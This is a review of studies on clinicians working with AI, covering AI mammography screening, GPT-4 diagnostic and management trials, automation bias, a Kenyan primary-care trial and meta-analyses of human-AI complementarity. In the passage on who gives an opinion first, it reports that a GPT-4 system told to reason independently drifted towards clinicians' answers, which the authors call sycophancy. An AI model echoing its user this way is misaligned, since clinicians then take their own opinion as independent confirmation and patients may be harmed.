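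In the group that used AI, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Each warning appeared when one radiologist had judged the case normal, and the other might still have flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers therefore seems too strong. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

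The researchers hadn't expected radiologists to choose their software partly based on the AI's result. The list of cases already showed which ones the AI had tagged "normal". Some radiologists read those cases with the AI software, then read the rest in their usual program, which had better tools for examining suspicious images and made consensus conferences easier. This gave the AI group a higher proportion of healthy women. The AI had tagged 59.4 per cent of that group's mammograms as normal, compared with 53.3 per cent of the control group's.

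The researchers corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use AI on a case, depending on whether it had a normal tag. They gave most weight to cases where AI use was about as likely as not, so pairs who nearly always or almost never used AI counted for little. The middle row below is a simpler recalculation from the published counts that gives both groups the same share of normal tags but doesn't adjust for who read the mammograms.

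| Adjustment | Cancers per 1,000: AI / no AI | Recalls per 1,000: AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 / 6.0 | 44.5 / 38.4 |
| AI's normal tag only | 6.9 / 5.6 | 46.6 / 36.4 |
| Normal tag and radiologists (published result) | 6.7 / 5.7 | 37.4 / 38.3 |

The gain in detection appears in every row, and the published estimate is 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 per cent). The recall result is less robust, because the AI group recalled more women before adjustment for the radiologists and slightly fewer afterwards. Presumably the radiologists who used AI most tended to recall more women even without it. That is plausible, but it means that the claim of more cancers detected without more recalls depends on the statistical model, whereas MASAI used randomisation to make its groups comparable.

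The correction also treats all mammograms without a normal tag alike. The study would underestimate the AI software's benefit if radiologists avoided using it for the most suspicious of these, and overestimate it if they opened the software when something worried them. Eisemann and colleagues ran a check with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8 per cent. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval runs from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so the check can't rule out a bias large enough to account for much of the gain.

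The normal tag may have caused some misses. Screening found 20 cancers among tagged mammograms in the AI group and 25 in the control group, although the AI group had far more tagged mammograms. At the control group's rate, screening would have found about 36 in the AI group. Radiologists also spent less time on tagged cases, an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others. Automation bias could explain these results, but so could chance or differences between radiologists. The number of cancers involved is also small next to the 204 found after safety-net warnings.

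### Are the extra cancers overdiagnosis?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She may then have surgery and other treatment she did not need. The main worry is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells inside the milk ducts, because some cases never become invasive.

PRAIM partly supports the objection. With AI, detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounted for more than half of the extra cancers. Detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, radiologists with AI found more of the lowest grade and fewer of the highest. This is the opposite of what a screening programme is meant to achieve, though it may also be due to chance because the study compared many subgroups.

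MASAI is more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

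That argument is only partly convincing. A programme that caught dangerous cancers early would find small cancers that haven't spread, but harmless cancers would look the same. The grades are better evidence, because high-grade disease is more likely to progress.

Eisemann and colleagues also reply that some of the extra DCIS would otherwise have become invasive and appeared between screenings or at the next round. Researchers can test this by following the women. MASAI's AI group had about 420 cancers, including both screening and interval cancers, and its double-reading group had about 355. Randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers at the start, so most of the 65 extra cases were probably cancers that double reading would have found later or never. If the AI only brought their diagnosis forward, later screening rounds should find roughly 65 fewer cancers in the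 AI group. If later rounds find no fewer, many of the extra cases were probably overdiagnosed. Slow-growing cancers might take more than one round to show up, so researchers will need results from several later rounds.

Overdiagnosis would also affect how to judge radiologists who reject an AI's warning. They may be missing a dangerous cancer, or sparing a woman treatment she doesn't need. PRAIM's follow-up of the rejected safety-net cases should help distinguish the two.

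### AI as the only reader

PRAIM calculates what would happen if no radiologist read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would do 56.7 per cent fewer readings. Detection would still be 16.7 per cent higher than under double reading without AI, and recalls 15.0 per cent lower. The programme would miss the 20 cancers that radiologists had found despite the tag, but far more women would avoid an unnecessary recall. The calculation was retrospective, and radiologists might behave differently if they saw only the more suspicious cases.

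A Spanish trial has since tested such a division of work prospectively. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two strategies on the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every case without AI. In the second, the AI cleared low-risk cases by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The AI cleared 19,917 women, nearly two-thirds, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Radiologists also read these women's mammograms for the standard double reading, so no woman's result was left to the AI.

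Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, too much for the strategy to count as non-inferior on that measure. A triage filter normally can't be more sensitive than the radiologists who read the scans it passes on, but in this trial those radiologists had AI support that the comparison group lacked.

The extra recalls may be acceptable, because the number of recalls per cancer found barely changed. Standard reading recalled 4.8 per cent of the women and found 198 cancers, or about 7.6 recalls per cancer. The AI strategy added roughly 220 recalls and 30 cancers, about the same ratio. Whether the extra recalls are justified depends again on how many of those 30 cancers would have caused harm. The extra cancers and recalls both came from ordinary digital mammography. In tomosynthesis, which builds a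 three-dimensional image, detection and recalls stayed stable while workload fell by 65.5 per cent.

The AI in this trial could clear women, but not recall them, on its own. Most studies of AI reading every mammogram are still retrospective. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's system, used 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1 per cent and a specificity of 94.3 per cent, compared with 43.7 and 95.2 per cent for the first human reader. The sensitivities look low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, so cancers that appeared after the screening also counted as missed. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but a flag on an old mammogram doesn't show that readers would have recalled the woman after a consensus discussion.

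American results are less favourable to AI alone. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that when researchers counted every case of intermediate or elevated risk as positive, the AI recalled significantly more women than radiologists did. On digital mammograms, it produced 7,365 false alarms at that threshold, about twice as many as when only elevated risk counted as positive. A threshold that works well for choosing which cases a radiologist should read may therefore be a poor one for deciding whom to recall.

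A threshold that worked on old mammograms may not work in a new clinic. When NHS researchers ran Google's system alongside normal care at 12 sites, without letting it affect decisions, the AI's scores had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold. In double reading, radiologists would probably notice at the consensus discussion if the AI suddenly flagged many odd cases. If an AI cleared women by itself, a shift towards fewer flags would send women with cancer home, and the programme might not find out until the interval cancers appeared.

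## Doctors using language models: order of opinions, wrong advice and patient outcomes

Doctors can describe a patient to a language model in ordinary words and ask what might be wrong or what to do next. In two randomised trials with written cases, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but no higher than GPT-4 alone, a result called augmentation without complementarity. In other trials, doctors did worse when researchers planted errors in a model's advice. In a trial that followed patients in Kenyan clinics, notes and treatment plans were better with a language model, but there was no detectable fall in treatment failure.

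### Choosing tests and treatments with GPT-4

Management reasoning means deciding which tests and treatments a patient should have, and when to wait. These decisions often have several reasonable answers. A patient with a two-centimetre lump in the lung may need an immediate biopsy if they are unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans if they have a short life expectancy.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomised 92 American doctors to two groups between November 2023 and April 2024. Both groups could use their usual references, and one could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. The doctors had an hour for up to five cases based on real patients. New information arrived in stages, and the doctors couldn't change earlier answers. Experts had written a scoring list for each case that gave points for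 every reasonable answer, so a score below half isn't a fail.

Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and those without it averaged 35.7. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 6.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 alone five times, and its 25 answers averaged 43.7.

The comparison with GPT-4 alone is much less precise. The data are compatible with doctors raising GPT-4's score by up to 7 points or lowering it by up to 9. GPT-4 alone averaged 8 points higher than unaided doctors, but that difference wasn't significant either. Asking one model the same five questions repeatedly shows little about how it would do on other cases, so the analysis rightly treated the 25 answers as coming from a single participant.

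Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, but the extra time explains little of their advantage. Each additional minute was associated with 0.6 more points, or 1.2 points for two minutes, and the advantage was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time.

The length of the answers matters more, because longer answers scored higher and wrong statements lost no points. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for length, the advantage fell to 3.7 points, so GPT-4 may have helped partly by giving doctors more to write down. The adjustment could also remove some real benefit, because if GPT-4 reminds a doctor of an important test, the doctor will write a longer and better answer.

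Because wrong statements did not affect the scores, one reviewer also rated every response for possible harm, without knowing which group it came from. The reviewer judged harm at least moderately likely in 12.7 per cent of responses with GPT-4 and 14.3 per cent without it, and severe harm possible in 7.7 and 7.5 per cent respectively. The ratings give no sign that GPT-4 made the doctors' plans more dangerous or much safer.

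### Who gives an opinion first

In an earlier trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 alone did significantly better at diagnosis than doctors using it, who did no better than doctors without it. The researchers suspected that the doctors didn't know how to prompt the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore built the prompting into the system they tested in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, so that doctors only had to paste in the case.

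The system was GPT-4 with a long set of instructions and no further training. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI ranked five possible diagnoses and suggested seven next steps. It then combined both opinions in a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, showed whether the clinician, the AI or both had proposed it, and commented briefly on the evidence for and against. The clinician could question any of this before submitting a final answer. One participant objected that the AI had said a patient had a fever when the temperature was only 99.6°F, and the AI corrected itself.

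The clinician settles any disagreement with the AI herself, whereas in arbitration someone else would, and she may already have committed to one of the disputed answers.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, seventy doctors each worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomised them to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The table shows the results alongside those of the management trial.

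| Who answered | Management cases, average score | Diagnostic cases, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 35.7 | 75% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 43.0 | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7 | 87% |

Everett and colleagues report a score of 90 per cent for GPT-4 alone in their summary and 87 per cent in their results. The higher figure is probably the rounded median (89.5 per cent), and the other figures are averages. Neither group of doctors differed significantly from the AI alone, but the AI-alone score again rests on only 30 answers across the six cases. That score may also be a little low, because the AI suggested seven next steps without ranking them and the assessors marked only the first three.

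Reviewers have pooled clinical studies of simultaneous and sequential review, but this trial provides little evidence about which order is better overall. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher, with a confidence interval from 2 points lower to nearly 8 points higher. Its lead was clearer, at 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. That was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

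The 75 per cent for doctors without AI comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second. That group's rise to 82 per cent may partly reflect the chance to reconsider, since no doctors took a second look at a case without AI. The AI-first group's ten-point lead over this baseline doesn't have that problem, but the doctors who supplied the baseline knew they could revise their answers and may have tried less hard the first time.

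The AI also made some answers worse. Among doctors who saw its opinion after forming their own, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent.

It isn't clear that the synthesis produced the gains. Everett and colleagues credit the tailoring of GPT-4 for collaboration, which is reasonable because a better model doesn't explain the gains. The trial used the same cases as the 2024 trial, and both GPT-4 alone and unaided doctors scored about the same as before. But other things had changed. About 8 per cent of the new participants had never used generative AI, whereas 32 per cent were first-time users in 2024. Everyone also watched a demonstration of how to paste the whole case into the system, which alone would stop a doctor from giving the model only half the facts.

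The synthesis was optional for the group that saw the AI's answer first, and that group scored at least as well as the other. In a tenth of the second-opinion cases, the AI failed to show the synthesis. A study could test the effect of the synthesis by giving some doctors the same pasted case and AI answer without it.

### The AI's opinion is not always its own

People who see an opinion before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Everett and colleagues suspect that this happened to doctors who saw the AI's answer first. Anchoring would have raised their scores, since the AI was usually right.

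The AI's answers also shifted towards the doctors'. When the clinician went first, the system received the case and the clinician's answers together, and was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Everett and colleagues checked whether it did so in 29 cases from each group. The AI's own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had the clinician's answers, and in 3 per cent when it didn't. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

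A second opinion that partly repeats the first is weaker evidence than it appears. A clinician who reads in the synthesis that she and the AI both proposed a diagnosis will naturally take this as confirmation. If the AI listed the diagnosis because she had, she is counting her own opinion twice. Of the doctors who saw the AI's opinion second, 97 per cent said its recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

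Everett and colleagues connect the problem to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. Training models on human ratings can accidentally encourage it, because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Better instructions may not fix it, since these instructions were already explicit. It would be more reliable to give the model only the case, save its answer, and then add the clinician's.

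Human input can also improve a model's answers, as a 2025 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found when it gave language models the pooled input of physicians. Pooling probably helps because it cancels out some individual mistakes. If five physicians each had a 75 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. A model will usually benefit from leaning towards that majority, but not from leaning towards one mistaken doctor.

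To show complementarity, however, the combination would also have to beat the pooled physicians, because a model could raise its score just by copying a good consensus. This approach would also be expensive, since the hospital would have to pay several physicians to assess every patient, and their pooled opinion would already provide most of the benefit without the AI.

### When the advice is wrong

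Automation bias was a concern in aviation before it was one in medicine, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review says language models could plausibly make this bias worse, because fluent, assured text may convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors respond to errors in a language model's advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group the recommendations unchanged and inserted errors into three of the six for the other group.

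| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did not lower accuracy in the three cases without them, they lowered it by about 28 points in the other three. Since the group averaged 76 per cent overall, the doctors must have chosen the right leading diagnosis more than half the time even in the cases with errors. If every planted error made the AI's leading diagnosis wrong, a doctor who copied all six recommendations would have been right at most 50 per cent of the time. So the doctors rejected a good deal of the bad advice, though far from all of it.

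Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Doctors who got a wrong recommendation also missed out on a right one, and some of the 14-point drop may come from lacking that help rather than from being misled.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any inaccurate information would have this effect. A doctor given a false blood result will also diagnose less accurately, and no one would attribute that to trust in machines. To show that people defer to AI in particular, researchers would have to compare it with the same wrong advice attributed to a colleague. The breast-screening study of second readers made a similar comparison using wrong first opinions, and readers were more likely to correct the AI than a person.

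The reply seems right about the name, but a hospital still has to worry about the effect. A model that advises every doctor is a new source of wrong information, and it can repeat the same mistake across many patients. The name matters more for choosing a remedy. Warning doctors about AI should help if they trust machines too much, but if they can't recognise a plausible error from any source, they need another way to check the answer. The doctors in Pakistan had already received 20 hours of training, which is some reason to doubt that warnings are enough.

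Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestions.

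In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 novice medical students and included the missing comparison, a group that saw no AI explanation. Misleading explanations made students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students' confidence didn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking how sure they were would have been a poor safeguard. This trial is better evidence that bad advice does harm, but novices have little knowledge with which to judge a persuasive explanation.

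One way to protect doctors from wrong advice is to tell them which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a traffic light and numeric rating for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

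These ratings contain new information, although the researchers present them as a nudge. Three language models from different families produced them, so a red light amounted to a further opinion that the recommendation was wrong. The doctors may have thought harder about the case, or they may have followed the other models instead of ChatGPT. Either would be useful if the ratings are accurate, but doctors who follow the other models still depend on AI and could be misled whenever all the models make the same mistake.

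Doctors in real clinics may also rely on AI less than these experiments suggest. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether a computer could distinguish the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot, PreA, from those of doctors who didn't. It did hardly better than guessing. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors could have adopted a few wrong suggestions without changing the overall pattern of their notes. Tao and colleagues call the result compelling evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot, but it could equally mean that the chatbot had little influence on their decisions, good or bad.

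### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

Planting errors in half the recommendations shows the harm wrong advice can do, but a hospital also needs to know whether good advice makes up for it. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied the effects of both good and wrong advice in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They tested three AI tools that combined recommendations and explanations in different ways to help nurses recognise patients on the verge of an emergency.

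In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely remotely monitored patients were to need urgent care. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while inaccurate ones made it fall sharply. These results don't cover AI working alone, so they can't show whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They also come almost entirely from students.

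Whether such a tool helps on balance depends on how often it is right. Let G be the average gain when the AI is right, L the average loss when it is wrong, and r the share of cases in which it is right. The tool helps on average when

r·G > (1 − r)·L

or, rearranged, when

r > L / (G + L)

If a wrong prediction does as much harm as a right one does good, the AI has to be right more than half the time to help overall. If a wrong prediction does twice as much harm, the AI has to be right more than two-thirds of the time, and if it does ten times as much, more than about 91 per cent of the time. The larger ratios are realistic in patient monitoring, because a patient may die if a wrong prediction leads a nurse to miss an emergency, while a correct prediction often only confirms what she had already noticed.

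G and L depend on the people as well as the AI. A tool that lets nurses spot its mistakes has a smaller L, so it can help even if it is less accurate. Morey told Ohio State University, in *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, that no algorithm is perfect, so the people and the AI together must be able to cope when it performs badly. He and his colleagues recommend testing the two together, both on cases where the AI does well and on cases where it does badly. An average over typical cases can hide a large L, because when the AI is usually right there are few cases in which to observe L.

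### Patients in 16 Kenyan clinics

Most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a language model in the care of 9,691 real patients. The trial ran from April to July 2025 in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi owned by the private company Penda Health. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often no senior colleague to consult.

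The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o. As the officer fills in the patient's record, the model checks the entries and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one. The officer can read its suggestions, copy parts of them or ignore them. The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it could show at most augmentation, meaning that officers did better with the tool than without it.

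A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. With AI, the odds of better ratings for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high. Agweyu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of better care as well as better documentation, but the evidence for better care is weaker because officers could copy the model's text into the notes that the panel rated. A good plan in the notes helps the patient only if the officer carries it out. The trial found no significant difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly, prescribed malaria drugs wrongly, or diagnosed high blood pressure and malnutrition.

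The AI did not significantly affect whether treatment failed within 14 days, either. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a delayed referral. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent).

The raw percentages slightly favour the clinics' usual care, but the planned analysis, which allowed for differences between clinics and between officers, leans towards AI. The estimated odds of treatment failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The results can differ because the researchers randomised officers, not clinics, and the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across clinics. The busiest clinic, Zimmerman, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and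 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unconnected with AI, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was.

The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. That would be a worthwhile benefit for a tool that cost 4 cents a patient to run. The trial was too small to confirm it, though, because Agweyu and colleagues chose the number of patients to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a much bigger effect, a halving of treatment failure from 2 to 1 per cent.

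The table shows roughly what the trial could detect, assuming a failure rate of 2 per cent without AI. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so the table uses the researchers' allowance for this, which raises the number of patients needed by half.

| True failure rate with AI | Chance that this trial would detect the difference | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
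| 1.0% | 90% | 7,000 |
| 1.5% | 33% | 32,000 |
| 1.8% | 9% | 220,000 |

The trial therefore makes it unlikely that AI Consult halves treatment failure. But if the tool prevented a quarter of failures, about the adjusted estimate, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect two times out of three.

A halving was an ambitious target. Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, many of which clear up on their own. Better decisions can't change the outcome for patients who would have recovered anyway, or for those who don't take their medicine. Penda's clinics already audited their officers' work and gave them feedback, so there were probably fewer mistakes left to prevent than in most clinics.

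The officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered the officers' decisions on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. Ignoring good advice was evidently a bigger problem than accepting bad advice, as it was among the clinicians treating simulated injured children. The researchers gave the officers no incentive to use the tool, so the trial measured the effect of simply making it available.

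The trial raised no particular safety concerns, but it was too small to settle whether the tool was safe. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without AI went to hospital or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

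Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, which was more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. This comparison excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software, and comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

Researchers could learn more from fewer patients by enrolling those at higher risk. If treatment would otherwise fail for 10 per cent of them, about 6,000 patients would be enough to detect a one-quarter fall in failures, compared with 32,000 at Penda's failure rate. Researchers could also have the model record a plan for each patient before the officer writes anything, and ask the panel to rate both plans. That would add an AI-alone arm for decisions, but not for patient outcomes.

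## Fifty-two clinical studies pooled

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, pooled data from 52 clinical studies. They found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. AI helped more when clinicians saw its output along with the case than when they judged the case first, and it helped junior clinicians more than senior ones. Juniors probably gain more mainly because the AI outperforms them by a wider margin. That would also explain why a larger meta-analysis covering many fields found that AI usually helps people, but that people with AI do worse on average than whichever of the two is better alone.

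### What reliability analysis measures

Reliability analysis is an engineering method for calculating how often a system will fail from how often its parts fail. Applied to diagnosis, it would start with how often the clinician and the AI are each right alone, calculate what they could achieve together, and compare this with what they did achieve.

Suppose a clinician is right 80 per cent of the time, an AI is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 per cent, of cases, so at least one is right in the other 97 per cent. The pair would be right that often only if someone could always tell which answer was correct when they disagreed, so a real pair will nearly always fall short of 97 per cent.

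According to the abstract, teams of clinicians and AI rarely achieve "full complementarity", but it gives no count. The term could mean beating both the clinician and the AI, in which case most of the combinations were no better than their stronger member. It could also mean reaching the 97 per cent ceiling, in which case a pair that scored 90 per cent would fall short even if it beat both. The first reading is more likely, because the abstract contrasts full complementarity with merely improving on the clinician.

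The abstract doesn't list specialties either, but it describes clinicians reviewing diagnostic cases, as does most research on clinicians and AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 88 of the 140 studies were about diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans. Of those, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. Three-way comparisons are therefore much more common in diagnosis than in research on generative AI as a whole.

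### Seeing the AI's output with the case

Liu and colleagues found greater benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time (the simultaneous mode) than when they made an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output (the sequential mode).

One likely reason is that people tend to keep an answer once they have chosen it, as the clinicians treating simulated injured children often did. This lowers accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the clinician, but it protects against the AI's mistakes. The advantage of the simultaneous mode may therefore depend on how accurate the AI was in these studies, and could disappear with a poor AI.

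The comparison is also mostly between different studies, which may have used different AI systems, tasks and clinicians. Sequential and simultaneous studies often measure the benefit differently. A sequential study can compare each clinician's first and final answers to the same case, whereas a simultaneous study needs a separate reading without AI, by other clinicians or by the same ones at another time. Randomising the order avoids these problems. Everett and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and found that the order made little difference.

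### Do juniors contribute, or just follow?

Studies in pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope, also found that juniors gained more from AI than seniors did. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and seniors' by 4.4. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight, rose with AI from 83.0 to 93.0 per cent for four juniors and from 94.0 to 97.1 per cent for four seniors.

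Seniors gain less from AI partly because they have less room to improve. In the breast study, AI eliminated about 59 per cent of the juniors' errors and 52 per cent of the seniors', so the relative benefit was nearly the same.

A simple model shows how juniors could gain more without contributing anything. Let h be the clinician's accuracy alone and a the AI's. Suppose that whenever they disagree, the clinician switches to the AI's answer with probability k, whether or not the AI is right. Switching helps when only the AI was right and hurts when only the clinician was. The difference between the shares of those two kinds of case is always a − h, however much their errors overlap, so

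gain from AI = k(a − h)

A clinician who follows the AI in half of their disagreements will move halfway to the AI's accuracy, so less accurate clinicians gain more. But this clinician cannot become more accurate than the AI without some ability to tell good advice from bad, as in the last row of the table. The AI in the table is right 90 per cent of the time, and the last row also applies only to yes-or-no questions on which the clinician and the AI make errors independently.

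| How the clinician uses the advice | Junior, 75% alone | Senior, 88% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in half of all disagreements | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| Switches in 80% when the AI is right, 30% when it is wrong | 90.8% | 94.0% |

The junior gains more than the senior in both rows, so a larger gain doesn't show whether the junior is using judgement. The useful comparison is between each clinician's score with the AI and the AI's score alone. In the last row, both clinicians score higher than the AI alone, but the senior does so by a wider margin because a senior is right more often when the AI is wrong.

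*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) included an AI-alone arm. Six radiologists, working with and without AI, used a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. The study scored their ratings with macro-F1, which combines the share of cases in each category that a reader finds with how often the reader is right to use that category.

| | Alone | With AI |
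|---|---|---|
| Mid-level radiologists | 46.1% | 56.4% |
| Senior radiologists | 51.1% | 55.0% |
| AI | 52.9% | – |

Mid-level and senior radiologists with AI both beat the AI alone, so they can't simply have copied it. Juniors also improved with AI, but the paper doesn't list them among those who beat it. Agreement among juniors doubled from 0.25 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement among the others rose only slightly. This could have happened because the juniors all moved towards the AI's answers, but they would also agree more if each became more accurate. With only six radiologists, none of these differences between experience levels is reliable.

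Sometimes the researchers decide in advance how much the junior contributes. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, clinicians looked for a missing bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of a fetus's brain. A formula then combined their confidence with the AI's probability, giving the AI 70 per cent of the weight for juniors and 50 per cent for seniors. If both numbers are treated as probabilities of an abnormality and the cut-off is 0.5, an AI probability above about 71 per cent outweighs a junior's certainty that there is no abnormality, but no AI probability can outweigh the same certainty from a senior. The combined result for juniors therefore depends mostly on the AI, which may be sensible, since the AI alone was right 97 per cent of the time and juniors 90.1 per cent.

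Clinicians' skill makes less difference to how much they gain from AI when all of them are already accurate. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analysed 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy was 90.09 per cent without AI and 90.61 per cent with it. Among radiologists equally good at judging their own accuracy, those one standard deviation more accurate without AI gained about 0.7 points less. Such comparisons can mislead, because a radiologist who was unlucky on the cases without AI will tend to do better on the next set anyway. Grouping clinicians by years of experience, as the pathology studies did, avoids that problem.

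Juniors' larger average gain can also make a larger risk hard to see. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies suggesting that trainee doctors and non-specialists may benefit more from AI but also accept its mistakes more readily. In the model, a high k produces both effects. If an update made a hospital's AI less accurate, performance would probably fall most among the juniors who had gained most from it.

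### A meta-analysis across many fields

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared humans alone, AI alone and the two working together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each for one performance measure under one set of conditions. According to Medical Economics, at least 20 of the experiments were in medicine.

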